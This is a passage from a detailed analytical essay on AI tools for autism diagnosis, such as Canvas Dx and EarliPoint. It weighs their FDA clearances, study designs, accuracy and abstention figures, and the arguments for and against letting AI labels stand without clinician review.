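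The eye-tracking score doesn't include the doctor's impression, so agreement between the two is more informative than with Canvas Dx. But the score is harder for a doctor to check, because nobody can look through 100,000 eye positions and see that the software misjudged a child who was tired or bored. With Canvas Dx, the doctor can watch the home video and decide that a parent misread a question.

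The doctor can weigh the score against all the other evidence about the child. Having a child watch videos for 15 minutes can't establish early onset or impairment in daily life, both of which DSM-5 requires. A full evaluation is also needed for a practical reason: about one in five of EarliPoint's positive and negative labels differed from the diagnoses of experts who were confident in their own judgment.

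### From specialist centres to "qualified clinicians"

The FDA has widened EarliPoint's authorised use twice since 2022.

| FDA decision | Who may use it | Child's age | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Clinicians in specialised developmental disabilities centres | 16 to 30 months | Positive, negative |
| March 2025 | "Qualified clinicians" | 16 to 30 months | Positive, negative |
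| March 2026 | "Qualified clinicians" | 16 to 95 months | Positive, negative, borderline |

The 2022 clearance, which Innolitics also reproduces, limited the device to people who diagnose autism professionally, the group most likely to notice a wrong label. The 2025 wording removed that restriction without specifying who counts as qualified. In the summary the FDA (2025) published, EarliTec calls the change a clarification and relies on the same clinical study as before. That study compared the device's labels with experts' diagnoses at six US sites, but didn't test what a community paediatrician does with the label.

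This matters more for safety than the 2026 change, which sounds bigger. EarliTec did run a new study for the older children, up to the eighth birthday. The borderline result also improves oversight, because the clinician can see which scores are too close to the cutoff to be conclusive.

The authorised use of Canvas Dx has been stable since 2021. A healthcare provider may use it for children aged 18 to 72 months when a parent, caregiver or provider is concerned about developmental delay. The FDA (2025) approved some kinds of future software changes in advance, but kept the condition that the device is an adjunct and not "a stand-alone diagnostic device".

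Cognoa and The Ability Center's *Ability Center brings Cognoa's Canvas Dx to Saudi Arabia* (2026) announces a service in English and Arabic. The trial behind the FDA's decision required families to have functional English at home, so it can't show how well the device's questions work in Arabic. Clinicians in Saudi Arabia therefore have more reason to check each label closely.

### The ECHO Autism study

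The most direct test of this approach in primary care is the Missouri study by Sohl and colleagues. It took place within ECHO Autism, a programme that trains primary care clinicians to diagnose autism in their own communities. The clinicians take a two-day course in the Screening Tool for Autism in Toddlers and Young Children (STAT), a structured observation that takes about 20 minutes, and must show that they score it consistently. They also join 90-minute case discussions twice a month. In the study, clinicians used Canvas Dx instead of the STAT.

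Seven doctors took part, all already qualified under the programme to diagnose autism independently. Between April 2022 and November 2023, the team enrolled 109 children aged 18 to 72 months with a suspected developmental delay. After the first visit, 100 were eligible, and 80 completed the study. Their average age was three and a half, and 30% were girls.

After the history, interview and observation at the first visit, the doctor prescribed Canvas Dx for eligible children. The parent, analyst and doctor then completed their parts of the assessment.

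At the second visit, the doctor considered the device's output along with the other evidence, made or ruled out the diagnosis, and told the family. After a negative label, the doctor could look for other causes of the delay. The doctor had to decide from the history, the observation and the interview if the result was indeterminate.

Children diagnosed with autism returned about three months later for a third visit to discuss the family's progress in finding services. Sohl and colleagues conclude that their approach led to earlier diagnosis and treatment, but they don't report when treatment began.

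Diagnosis took an average of 39 days from enrolment, with a median of 14 days. The team compared this with average waits at Missouri's specialist centres over a two-year period, which were 180 days for children under five and 264 days for older children. On these figures, families waited 141 to 225 fewer days. They also travelled an average of 52 miles to the appointment, compared with 97 miles to the nearest specialist centre.

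The device produced a label for 42 of the 80 children, or 52.5%, and the doctor's diagnosis matched the label every time.

| Device result | Doctor diagnosed autism | Doctor ruled out autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Indeterminate | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Negative | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The device gave a label to 40 of the 48 autistic children but to only two of the 32 who weren't autistic, and almost all the labels were positive. For nearly every child without autism, the doctor decided without a label from the device. The device therefore suits a service whose main aim is to get autistic children into treatment sooner, but it is less help to a doctor who needs to know what else might explain a child's delay.

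The perfect agreement also rests on small numbers. At the usual 95% confidence level, 40 correct labels out of 40 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 91%. The two negative labels were both correct, but that is compatible with a rate as low as 16%, so the study provides almost no evidence about how far to trust a negative label.

Fifty of the 54 parents who answered the question were satisfied with the evaluation, and 67 of 73 felt comfortable using the device. The doctors were more divided. Five of the seven said it worked well in their practice, and four said it added information to their diagnostic impression. Only three agreed that it saved them time overall, while two disagreed and two were unsure. Six named technology as a barrier, but none had done so for the STAT, a pen-and-paper test.

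### How much of this was the software?

The doctors saw the output before they decided, so their agreement can't count as an independent check on its accuracy. They may have agreed because the label was right, or because seeing it influenced them. The algorithm had also used their own answers as input. In a cleaner design, each doctor would have recorded a diagnosis before seeing the label, and the study would then have measured how often the label changed that diagnosis and whether the change was for the better.

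The time saving is also hard to attribute to the device, because the study had no control group. These doctors could already diagnose autism without the device, and they did so for all 38 children with an indeterminate result. They might have been just as quick with the STAT. The comparison with specialist centres shows that families can see a trained local doctor much sooner than a distant specialist. That is a good argument for training more local doctors, but it doesn't show what the software added. Sohl and colleagues also write that the STAT predicts autism less well than Canvas Dx, but they didn't compare the two on the same children.

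Even as an estimate of the time saved by the whole service, the figure is rough. The specialist waits are measured only to the first appointment, and a diagnosis may take longer, so the true saving could be larger. But the study measured time from enrolment, which left out any earlier wait to see the local doctor, and it excluded the 20 eligible children who didn't finish. I still expect a large saving, because the gap between two weeks and six months is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

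Cognoa sponsored the study and covered the cost of the device. Three of the ten authors are Cognoa employees with stock options, including Taraman, the chief executive. Sohl (2025) discloses consulting fees from the company before the study began. Sohl also worked on the device's main trial, which Megerian, Dey and colleagues report in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device*. An independent third party analysed the data, and the leaders of Cognoa and ECHO Autism couldn't see the results until after the first analysis. These steps guard against tampering with the numbers but don't address the choice to run a study without a comparison group.

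In the later study by Resnik and colleagues, Canvas Dx labelled 22 of 28 children at a specialist clinic. The specialists, who could see the output, rejected two of the labels, one positive and one negative. So a clinician's confirmation can be more than a formality, at least when the clinician is a specialist. One specialist said the device had confirmed their impression without necessarily changing their decision, and suggested it might help less specialised providers more.

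### Who is able to confirm

That suggestion is open to the cautious view's objection that less specialised doctors are poorly placed to notice a wrong label. According to the FDA's decision, Canvas Dx is labelled for professionals who are trained and qualified to interpret a behavioural assessment and to diagnose autism. The seven ECHO doctors clearly met that standard. A paediatrician who has never diagnosed autism may be able to complete the questionnaire in six minutes, but judging the result takes much more skill.

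Several autism researchers had doubts about Canvas Dx from the start. Catherine Lord, who helped create the ADOS, told The Transmitter in 2021 that the device "may cause more harm than help". Matthew Goodwin of Northeastern University wanted evidence that it was more accurate, cheaper or easier to scale than the standard assessment. Stephen Sheinkopf, then at Brown University, thought it might work as a second-level screening tool, used after a concern has been raised to decide who needs a full evaluation, but was cautious about using it as a formal diagnostic test. EarliTec, a competitor, also described Canvas Dx as a screening aid in its 2022 application, because the device had labelled only 32% of the children in its main trial.

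The Missouri study shows that trained primary care doctors can fit the device into their work and reach diagnoses quickly, and most parents were happy with the result. But it doesn't settle Goodwin's point, because it never compared the device with a standard assessment of the same children.

Sheinkopf also argued that software can't make up for a lack of well-trained and properly paid clinicians, and supporters of confirmation can agree. ECHO Autism combined the software with months of training and regular advice from specialists, and the case for a proposed diagnosis is much stronger there than in a practice that buys the software to avoid the training. Researchers could test how much the label itself contributes by randomly assigning children to evaluations with or without it, using both ECHO-trained doctors and ordinary paediatricians. Specialists who don't know the software's output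 would also diagnose every child.

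## The case for letting some AI diagnoses stand without a clinician

The doctors in the Missouri study agreed with all 42 labels that Canvas Dx produced. A supporter of autonomous diagnosis would question whether those 42 families gained anything from the doctor's review. If software is as accurate as clinicians on clear cases and gives no label for the rest, reviewing the clear cases uses up scarce appointments and may lead doctors to replace some correct labels with wrong ones.

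Suppose a clinic has 300 children on its waiting list and can assess 20 a month, so the last child waits 15 months. If software settled 30% of the cases without a clinician, 90 families would have an answer within days, and the last of the other 210 children would wait 10.5 months. If a clinician had to confirm every label, all 300 children would still need an appointment, though some appointments might be shorter.

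Clinician review can reduce accuracy when the software is already right most of the time. Suppose the software labels 100 clear cases and gets 95 right. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong labels corrects three of the five errors. But if the same reviewer also rejects 4% of the right labels, that adds about four new errors, leaving slightly more than before. In general, if the software is right with probability p, review improves accuracy only when the reviewer is more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. That threshold is 4 for software that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

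Someone who only reviews the software's input would struggle to reach 19, but a clinician who meets the child and can order tests has a better chance.

### Who makes this argument

Nobody currently seems to defend autonomous diagnosis of autism or any other developmental condition. Cognoa and EarliTec sell their devices as aids to a clinician. *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos* describes a fully automatic Korean system, but its developers present it as a complement to clinical evaluation.

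The closest thing to a defence of letting AI diagnoses stand without a clinician appears in Stanford HAI's *Gamifying Autism Diagnosis and Treatment* (2022), which reports that Dennis Wall's team at Stanford wanted its models eventually to diagnose autism "without human assistance". Wall's group has since become more cautious. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a home-video system that would use a risk score to send a child either to an ordinary appointment or to a faster human review.

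The argument therefore comes from writing about medicine in general. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, excerpted in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, in tasks such as taking a history and making a diagnosis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. The essay also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better than people.

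The four acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations. In one comparison, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The examples reported in Medical Economics include no study of child development. Two of the four also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

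Doctors' organisations disagree, and they have an interest in the outcome too. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which no physician wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight.

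Another argument for letting AI diagnoses stand is that some places have no clinician to review them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work where medical expertise is scarce. This argument fits autism better than the claim that AI outperforms doctors. Wall told Stanford HAI that more than 83% of US counties had no autism diagnosis services. If AI labels require review, a family in one of those counties may go a long time without any label. But a doctor elsewhere could review the case by video, sparing the family a long drive.

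### The precedent in eye care

Autonomous AI already screens for eye disease caused by diabetes. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage in ordinary doctors' offices. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* calls it the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

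Staff photograph the patient's retinas and upload the pictures. If the quality is good enough, the software returns a positive or negative result. A positive result means it has detected "more than mild" disease, and the patient should see an eye specialist for further evaluation and possible treatment. After a negative result, the patient comes back for another screening in 12 months.

In the main trial, which enrolled 900 primary care patients, the device had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. It would therefore miss about 13 of every 100 people with more than mild disease, but yearly screening gives another chance to detect it. Three such systems now have FDA clearance. Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that one of them, AEYE-DS, works with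 a handheld camera and gave a result for more than 99% of patients in its trials. Canvas Dx, by contrast, gave a label to about half the children it assessed in Missouri.

Without a clinician, these systems only screen patients. A positive result leads to a specialist visit, whereas an autonomous autism diagnosis would end the evaluation and send the child to therapy. A negative autism label also has no built-in second check, unless a service arranges one. The closest equivalent in child development would be software that either refers a family to a specialist or recommends repeating the check in six months.

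The eye systems also have a narrow purpose. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, a health insurer, notes that IDx-DR should not be used to look for any other disease, and that patients still need full eye examinations. Software that labels only autism is just as narrow, but families come to a clinic with a broader question.

The biggest difference is what the software examines. In the IDx-DR trial, trained graders at a reading centre scored detailed retinal photographs on a numbered severity scale. "More than mild" meant level 35 or above, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. Other graders can score the same photographs and settle a disagreement by looking again. A bleeding vessel doesn't depend on the patient's mood or tiredness, whereas a child's behaviour changes with the day and the company, and a video records only a few minutes of it.

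### Which cases could software settle?

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful version of the argument, which would divide cases among AI alone, a clinician alone, and the two together. Designers would first ask whether the task depends heavily on context. Reading scans and tissue samples usually doesn't, so it suits delegation better than intensive care does. Designers would then consider the patient's history, the importance of the decision, the software's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the software and clinicians.

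One example is software for bowel biopsies, 30–40% of which are normal. The software could report some of the normal samples alone, but a pathologist would review any abnormal result, even if the software was confident, because more depends on it. Neural networks are also often confident when they are wrong, so confidence isn't a sufficient test. ChestLink, a European-certified system, works on a similar principle with chest X-rays. According to *Beyond autonomy*, which argues against autonomous AI doctors, ChestLink reports 36.4% of normal X-rays without a radiologist and has a sensitivity of 99.9%.

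Under these rules, software could make very few autism decisions without a clinician. A positive label has serious consequences, so a clinician should review it. It may be safer to let negative labels stand, but few children in a referral clinic have nothing to diagnose. In the main Canvas Dx trial, specialists diagnosed at least one neurodevelopmental disorder in 91% of the children for whom the device gave neither a positive nor a negative result, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Efficient and Early Autism Diagnosis*.

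The software also does best on the easiest comparison. In *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system called ASDchat on recordings of 1,035 Chinese children and teenagers at 27 sites. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure of random pairs of children that Santra and colleagues used for motor imitation. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ASDchat scored 0.953 at telling autistic children from typically developing ones. On the comparison that matters in a referral clinic, telling autistic children from those with a different condition, such as ADHD, intellectual disability or hearing loss, it scored only 0.719.

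Claims that software is "as accurate as clinicians" also depend on what information the clinicians had. Honarmand and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on clinicians' ratings of 400 home videos, then tested it on videos of 49 autistic and 50 neurotypical children. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the model was right for 72% of the children, missing 18 of the autistic children and labelling 10 of the neurotypical ones autistic. Clinicians were right for 70%, but they had only the same short clips, typically about a minute and a half long. Accuracy rose to 77% when the model instead scored 30 behaviours and a separate program turned the scores into a label.

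Supporters can reply that the models are improving fast. Azizian, Honarmand and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, had seven versions of Gemini rate behaviour in 50 YouTube videos. When a simple classifier used those ratings to predict autism, its accuracy rose from 72–80% with the oldest generation to 85–90% with the 2.5 models. Clinicians' ratings gave 88%. Newer models may well do better, but they can't recover information that the video doesn't contain. All 50 children were also either neurotypical or, by their parents' account, autistic, so the study didn't test whether the ratings could distinguish autism from other developmental conditions.

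### What happened when people replaced uncertain AI features

Rasool and Washington (2026), in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, tested how much human help one automatic system needed. They used 100 videos, half of autistic and half of neurotypical children, from Guess What?, a phone game in which a child acts out pictures for an adult to guess. Software classified the child's facial expression in individual frames as one of seven emotions. When it was unsure or couldn't classify a frame, vetted online workers labelled the expression instead.

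With the AI's features alone, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.76 when human labels replaced the uncertain features. At the strictest confidence threshold, people had to label 597 of 1,000 frames, and the system identified 66% of the autistic children on average, compared with 51% at the most lenient threshold. The results didn't improve steadily at the thresholds in between.

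With only 50 children in each group, both AUROC figures are imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95% ranges of about 0.43 to 0.65 for the AI alone and 0.67 to 0.85 with human help. The gap probably isn't due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. Rasool and Washington call their findings exploratory and say the results neither isolate the effect of the human labels nor establish that the system can diagnose autism. The sample also had no separate group of children with other developmental conditions.

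The study tested one facial-emotion pipeline, so the 0.54 is a poor guide to what AI can do with home videos. *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports a combined AUROC of 0.90 for a 2024 AI-only system that used videos from the same game but measured eye gaze, head position and facial landmarks. Rasool and Washington also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which can take in a whole video with its sound. Their result is good evidence against letting this pipeline work alone, but it isn't evidence that clinicians catch wrong diagnoses, because the workers labelled facial expressions and never reviewed a diagnosis.

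### AI that interviews the patient

Conversational AI could also take over the assessment interview. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) asks a patient about symptoms by text and works out possible diagnoses. Its developers have tested two ways of keeping a physician involved.

In the first, a physician reviews the case before the patient hears any diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE that takes the history but may not give individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks each message and removes any such advice. The system then drafts a medical note with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician can read the whole conversation, edit the draft, and either approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient.

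The team tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. Independent physicians rated its histories, diagnoses and plans above those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors who worked under the same restrictions. The researchers warn that the test probably underestimates the clinicians' ability, because they don't normally have to take a history without giving advice.

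In the second arrangement, patients hear the possible diagnoses first and see a doctor afterwards. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with the AI, AMIE, up to five days before the visit while a physician watched live, ready to step in. No physician had to stop a conversation for safety, though one corrected AMIE after it referred to a past operation as upcoming.

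Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had gone on to see a doctor. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its first seven suggestions included it in 90%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the doctors' lists. These lists are useful to a doctor, but AMIE's first suggestion is wrong too often to stand without one.

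Neither study tested an autonomous system, since a physician made the final decision in both. The Boston study also excluded children and mental health complaints. A similar system might interview parents about a child's early development, which would save a clinician some of the hours a full assessment takes, but someone would still have to observe the child.

### Chatbots at home

Some parents already ask a general chatbot about their child's development, with no clinician involved. In *Is it a Reliable Guide*, parents described using generative AI to check developmental norms and get quick guidance before they contacted a professional. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* gives reasons why parents look online, including poor access to services, short appointments and language they can't follow.

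A chatbot's answer has no official standing and won't get therapy covered by an insurer, so it isn't an autonomous diagnosis in the full sense, but a family may still act on it. A mother might write that her two-year-old lines up his cars and doesn't answer to his name, and ask whether he is autistic. She may leave out his repeated ear infections because they seem irrelevant. A good chatbot would ask about his hearing and suggest an evaluation, which could help a family whose doctor never offered a screening form. If the chatbot instead said yes, or told her not to worry, she might stop looking for help.

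The evidence on the quality of chatbots' answers is already old. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* includes a study by He and colleagues (2024) that compared responses to 239 online questions about autism. Physicians' answers received 47% of the preferences, ChatGPT's 35% and those of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, 18%. ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. Current chatbots are much stronger, but better answers to general questions don't show that a chatbot can correctly label a child from a parent's description alone.

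Purpose-built apps are a safer option for families at home. ACAMH's *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* describes SenseToKnow, which Dawson and colleagues developed and tested for toddlers aged 16 to 40 months. The app shows every child the same kind of short videos and doesn't rely only on parents' reports.

A chatbot's label can also affect a later assessment. A parent who has read "this sounds like autism" may remember the child's early years differently and answer a questionnaire with autism in mind. Those answers then go into tools such as Canvas Dx and into the history a clinician takes, where they can look like independent support for the chatbot's guess. A clinician can guard against this by asking what the family has already read or been told, and asking for examples of what the child actually did.

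## How often AI labels are right and how many children receive one

How much authority a diagnosis aid should have depends first on how often its labels are right. Sensitivity and specificity usually leave out children who got no label, but a parent who brings a child to a clinic doesn't know whether the software will label that child. It is more useful for that parent to know how many of all the children assessed got a right label, a wrong label or none.

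### Two thresholds and the gap between them

Canvas Dx gives no label when a child's score falls between its two thresholds, and other programs can do the same. If the score is a probability of autism between 0 and 1, a single threshold at 0.5 gives a positive label to a child who scores 0.51 and a negative label to one who scores 0.49. If only scores below 0.30 are negative and only those above 0.75 are positive, neither child gets a label. Moving the thresholds apart should reduce mistakes, because scores in the middle are usually the least reliable, but it leaves more families without an answer.

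Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, tried this on a deliberately messy collection of short videos of 1,031 children, 588 of them autistic. The videos came from parents, a phone game, YouTube and a research centre where children were waiting for therapy. Clinicians, students and online workers rated 30 behaviours in the videos, and an existing model calculated each child's probability of autism from six of those ratings. The team set a limit on how many children could go without a label, tried millions of pairs of thresholds, and kept the pair with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

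| Most children left without a label | Thresholds | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 0.40 and 0.55 | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| 20% | 0.37 and 0.69 | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| 30% | 0.30 and 0.75 | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| 40% | 0.19 and 0.71 | 85.9% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 0.16 and 0.85 | 86.4% | 74.9% |

In numbers of children, the 30% row means that the model labelled 707 correctly and 324 wrongly with one threshold. With two thresholds, it labelled roughly 722 children, 551 correctly and 171 wrongly. The other 309 received no label, but the model would have labelled them correctly only about half the time, no better than a coin toss. Nearly one in four of the remaining labels was still wrong.

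Specificity was slightly lower at the 40% abstention limit than with no abstention. Ko and colleagues write that reaching about 80% on both measures takes 20–30% abstention, but their own table contradicts this. Two scores of 80% add up to 160, and the highest sum they found with up to 40% abstention was 156.

Ko and colleagues chose the thresholds and tested them on the same videos. As they acknowledge, this tends to overstate performance, because the chosen thresholds partly fit the quirks of those children. The effect is probably small, since they tuned only two thresholds on more than a thousand children.

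The choice of children is a bigger problem. For the YouTube and parents' videos, the team kept a child only if the reported diagnosis matched the impression of a clinician who watched the video without knowing the diagnosis. This excluded autistic children who look typical for three minutes, but clinics have to assess those children too.

### What 425 children got from Canvas Dx

The thresholds in Canvas Dx had a fairer test because Cognoa chose them before the trial, which used new children. Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* that Cognoa and the FDA first agreed that more than 65% of positive labels and more than 85% of negative labels had to be right. Cognoa then chose thresholds that met these standards on its existing data, using cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to one part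 of the data and checks it on the rest.

Families enrolled 711 children aged 18 months to 6 years, all with a concern about their development. Only 425 completed both the device's assessment and the specialist evaluation. Among the 286 who did not, 126 dropped out before completing the device's assessment, and Megerian and colleagues estimate that Covid prevented about 100 specialist evaluations. The FDA's decision, which Innolitics reproduces, gives the overall results. Megerian and colleagues also divide the children without autism into those with another developmental or behavioural condition and those with none.

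| Device result | Autistic | Another condition | Neurotypical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| No label | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

Among the 135 children who got a label, sensitivity was 98.4% (63 of 64) and specificity was 78.9% (56 of 71). About 81% of the positive labels and 98% of the negative labels were right. With so few children, the true share of positive labels that are right could plausibly be from 70% to 89%.

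These percentages cover less than a third of the children. Of the 425 children, 119 (28%) received a correct label, 16 (4%) received a wrong one and 290 (68%) received none.

All 15 false positives went to children with another condition. The most common other conditions in the trial were language disorder, general developmental delay and ADHD, which are the conditions a doctor needs help telling apart from autism. A negative label was very reliable for ruling out autism, but 42 of the 57 children who got one had another condition, so families shouldn't take it to mean that their child has no condition.

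Megerian and colleagues write that without abstention, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. These estimates are too low because they count every unlabelled child as a mistake, and a device forced to label everyone would label some of those children correctly. The figures do show that about half of the autistic children got a correct positive label and fewer than one in five of the others got a correct negative one.

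### Canvas Dx since the trial

Sohl and colleagues note that Cognoa has since adjusted the thresholds to leave fewer children without a label. The company also analysed the first 254 prescriptions after the device went on sale. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, reports that 63.0% of children got a label, and that 92.4% of the positive labels and 97.6% of the negative ones were right.

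The higher accuracy of positive labels among children with prescriptions is probably due more to differences in the children than to the software. Of these children, 55% were autistic, compared with 29% in the trial. If the device had made errors at the same rates as in the trial, about 93% of its positive labels would have been right among children with prescriptions.

The rise in the share of children who receive a label is more impressive. Canvas Dx is more likely to give a label to autistic children than to others, so the higher proportion of autistic children would alone have raised the share from 32% to about 39%. Changes to the software probably account for much of the rest.

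But the comparison for the prescriptions was a less strict test of the device than the trial, in which a specialist examined each child in person. For the prescriptions, a panel of specialists worked from the same questionnaires and videos that the algorithm had used, without seeing its result. If a parent's answers described a child inaccurately, the panel and the algorithm could make the same mistake.

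Cognoa's staff also calculated the effect of moving the thresholds until 81% of the children had a label. This would have labeled another 45 children, 29 correctly and 16 incorrectly. To avoid every error, the device would have had to label only about 21% of the children.

The share of children who received a label also differed between the two smaller studies. It was 52.5% in Missouri and 79% at the hospital in Washington, where 68% of the children were autistic. Resnik and colleagues report a specificity of 80% at the hospital, but that figure is based on five children, so the true value could be from 38% to 96%.

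Newer versions sort the unlabelled children into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. In the development data that Resnik and colleagues cite, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these groups were autistic. Among the first 254 prescriptions, the shares were about 13%, 33% and 56%. The 13% share means a clinician can't treat a "low" result as a negative label.

The figures will keep changing because the FDA's 2025 clearance lets Cognoa move the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions under an agreed plan. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for that application, and the clearance summary repeats the original trial's results. It gives the share of children labelled as 31.76% but misprints the confidence interval as 63.58% to 87.67%. The trial's counts give an interval of about 27% to 36%.

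### EarliPoint's two sensitivities

EarliTec's 2026 filing, which Innolitics reproduces, combines two trials with 1,064 children. The company left 252 of them out of the accuracy figures because the experts weren't certain of their diagnoses. The remaining 812 divide as follows.

| | 16–30 months | 31–95 months | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 259 | 287 | 546 |
| Wrong label | 48 | 82 | 130 |
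| Borderline | 28 | 108 | 136 |
| Total | 335 | 477 | 812 |

Excluding children with borderline results, sensitivity is 80.2% (272 of 339) and specificity is 81.3% (274 of 337). Counting borderline results as negative lowers sensitivity to 69.0% (272 of 394) and raises specificity to 84.9%. The first pair of figures suits a clinic that investigates every borderline result. If a clinic treats "borderline" as "probably not autistic", the device in effect misses 31 of every 100 autistic children.

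The device does worse with the older children, whom the FDA added in 2026. It labeled 77% of the toddlers correctly but only 60% of the older group, and its results were borderline for 8% of the toddlers and 23% of the older group.

The borderline range also protects only against wrong negative labels, because it covers only children whom the previous version would have labelled negative. Among the toddlers, it withdrew 12 wrong negative labels and 16 right ones. The 144 positive labels stayed as they were, including 27 wrong ones. EarliTec applied the range to the toddlers' results after that trial had ended, so those figures may be somewhat too favourable as well.

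EarliTec's filing lists a likelihood ratio of 0.18 for a negative result in the older group, but the correct figure is 0.33, and the error could mislead a clinician. In that group, 46 of the 244 autistic children (18.9%) and 132 of the 233 other children (56.7%) got a negative result, and 18.9 divided by 56.7 is 0.33. The listed ratio and its interval (0.12 to 0.27) are identical to those for toddlers, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

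A clinician multiplies the ratio by the odds of autism before the test to get the odds after it. Suppose a five-year-old starts with an even chance, or odds of 1 to 1. After a negative result, the printed ratio gives odds of 0.18 to 1, a 15% chance of autism. The correct ratio gives a 25% chance, which is high enough that many clinicians would want to continue the assessment.

Out of every 100 children scored, the results compare like this:

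| | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas Dx, main trial | 28 | 4 | 68 |
| Canvas Dx, first 254 prescriptions | 59 | 4 | 37 |
| EarliPoint, both trials | 67 | 16 | 17 |
| Stanford video model, 30% limit | 53 | 17 | 30 |

EarliPoint labels most children and gets about one in six of all children wrong. Canvas Dx makes far fewer errors but leaves many more children without a label. The comparison isn't fair, because the groups of children differed and EarliPoint's figures leave out the 252 children whom the experts found hardest to diagnose. Including them lowers the share of children with an EarliPoint label known to be right from 67% to 51%.

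Research systems often look better than either device. *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, a meta-analysis, gives a combined sensitivity of 91.1% and specificity of 87.5% for 21 studies of children. The choice of children is a likelier explanation for these high figures than testing on familiar data. Although 15 of the meta-analysis's 26 studies relied on cross-validation, the five that used outside data did about as well. Chen and colleagues' results showed that a system can separate autistic children from typically developing ones very well and still do poorly when the other children have ADHD or a language disorder.

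### The same label in a different clinic

A positive label is less likely to be right where autism is rarer. At EarliPoint's sensitivity of 80.2% and specificity of 81.3%, a specialist clinic where 50 of 100 children are autistic would get about 40 correct positive labels and 9 wrong ones, so 81% of the positive labels would be right. A general practice where 20 of 100 children are autistic would get about 16 correct positive labels and 15 wrong ones, so only 52% would be right.

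In general, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and a share *p* of autistic children:

positive predictive value = *Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

| Autistic children among those tested | Positive labels that are right | Negative labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 64% |
| 50% | 81% | 80% |
| 29% | 64% | 91% |
| 20% | 52% | 94% |
| 10% | 32% | 97% |

The 29% row is probably the most relevant to community paediatricians, because 29% of children in the Canvas Dx trial were autistic and the trial accepted any concern about development. In EarliPoint's trials, 49% of the scored children were autistic. A paediatrician who reads in the filing that 81% of positive labels are right, and then tests every child with a delay, should expect a figure closer to two-thirds. It could be lower still, because a general practice also sees more mild and mixed cases, which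 may reduce the test's sensitivity and specificity.

*Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* reports that SenseToKnow, a screening app for toddlers, had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 80.8%, but only 40.6% of its positive results were correct.

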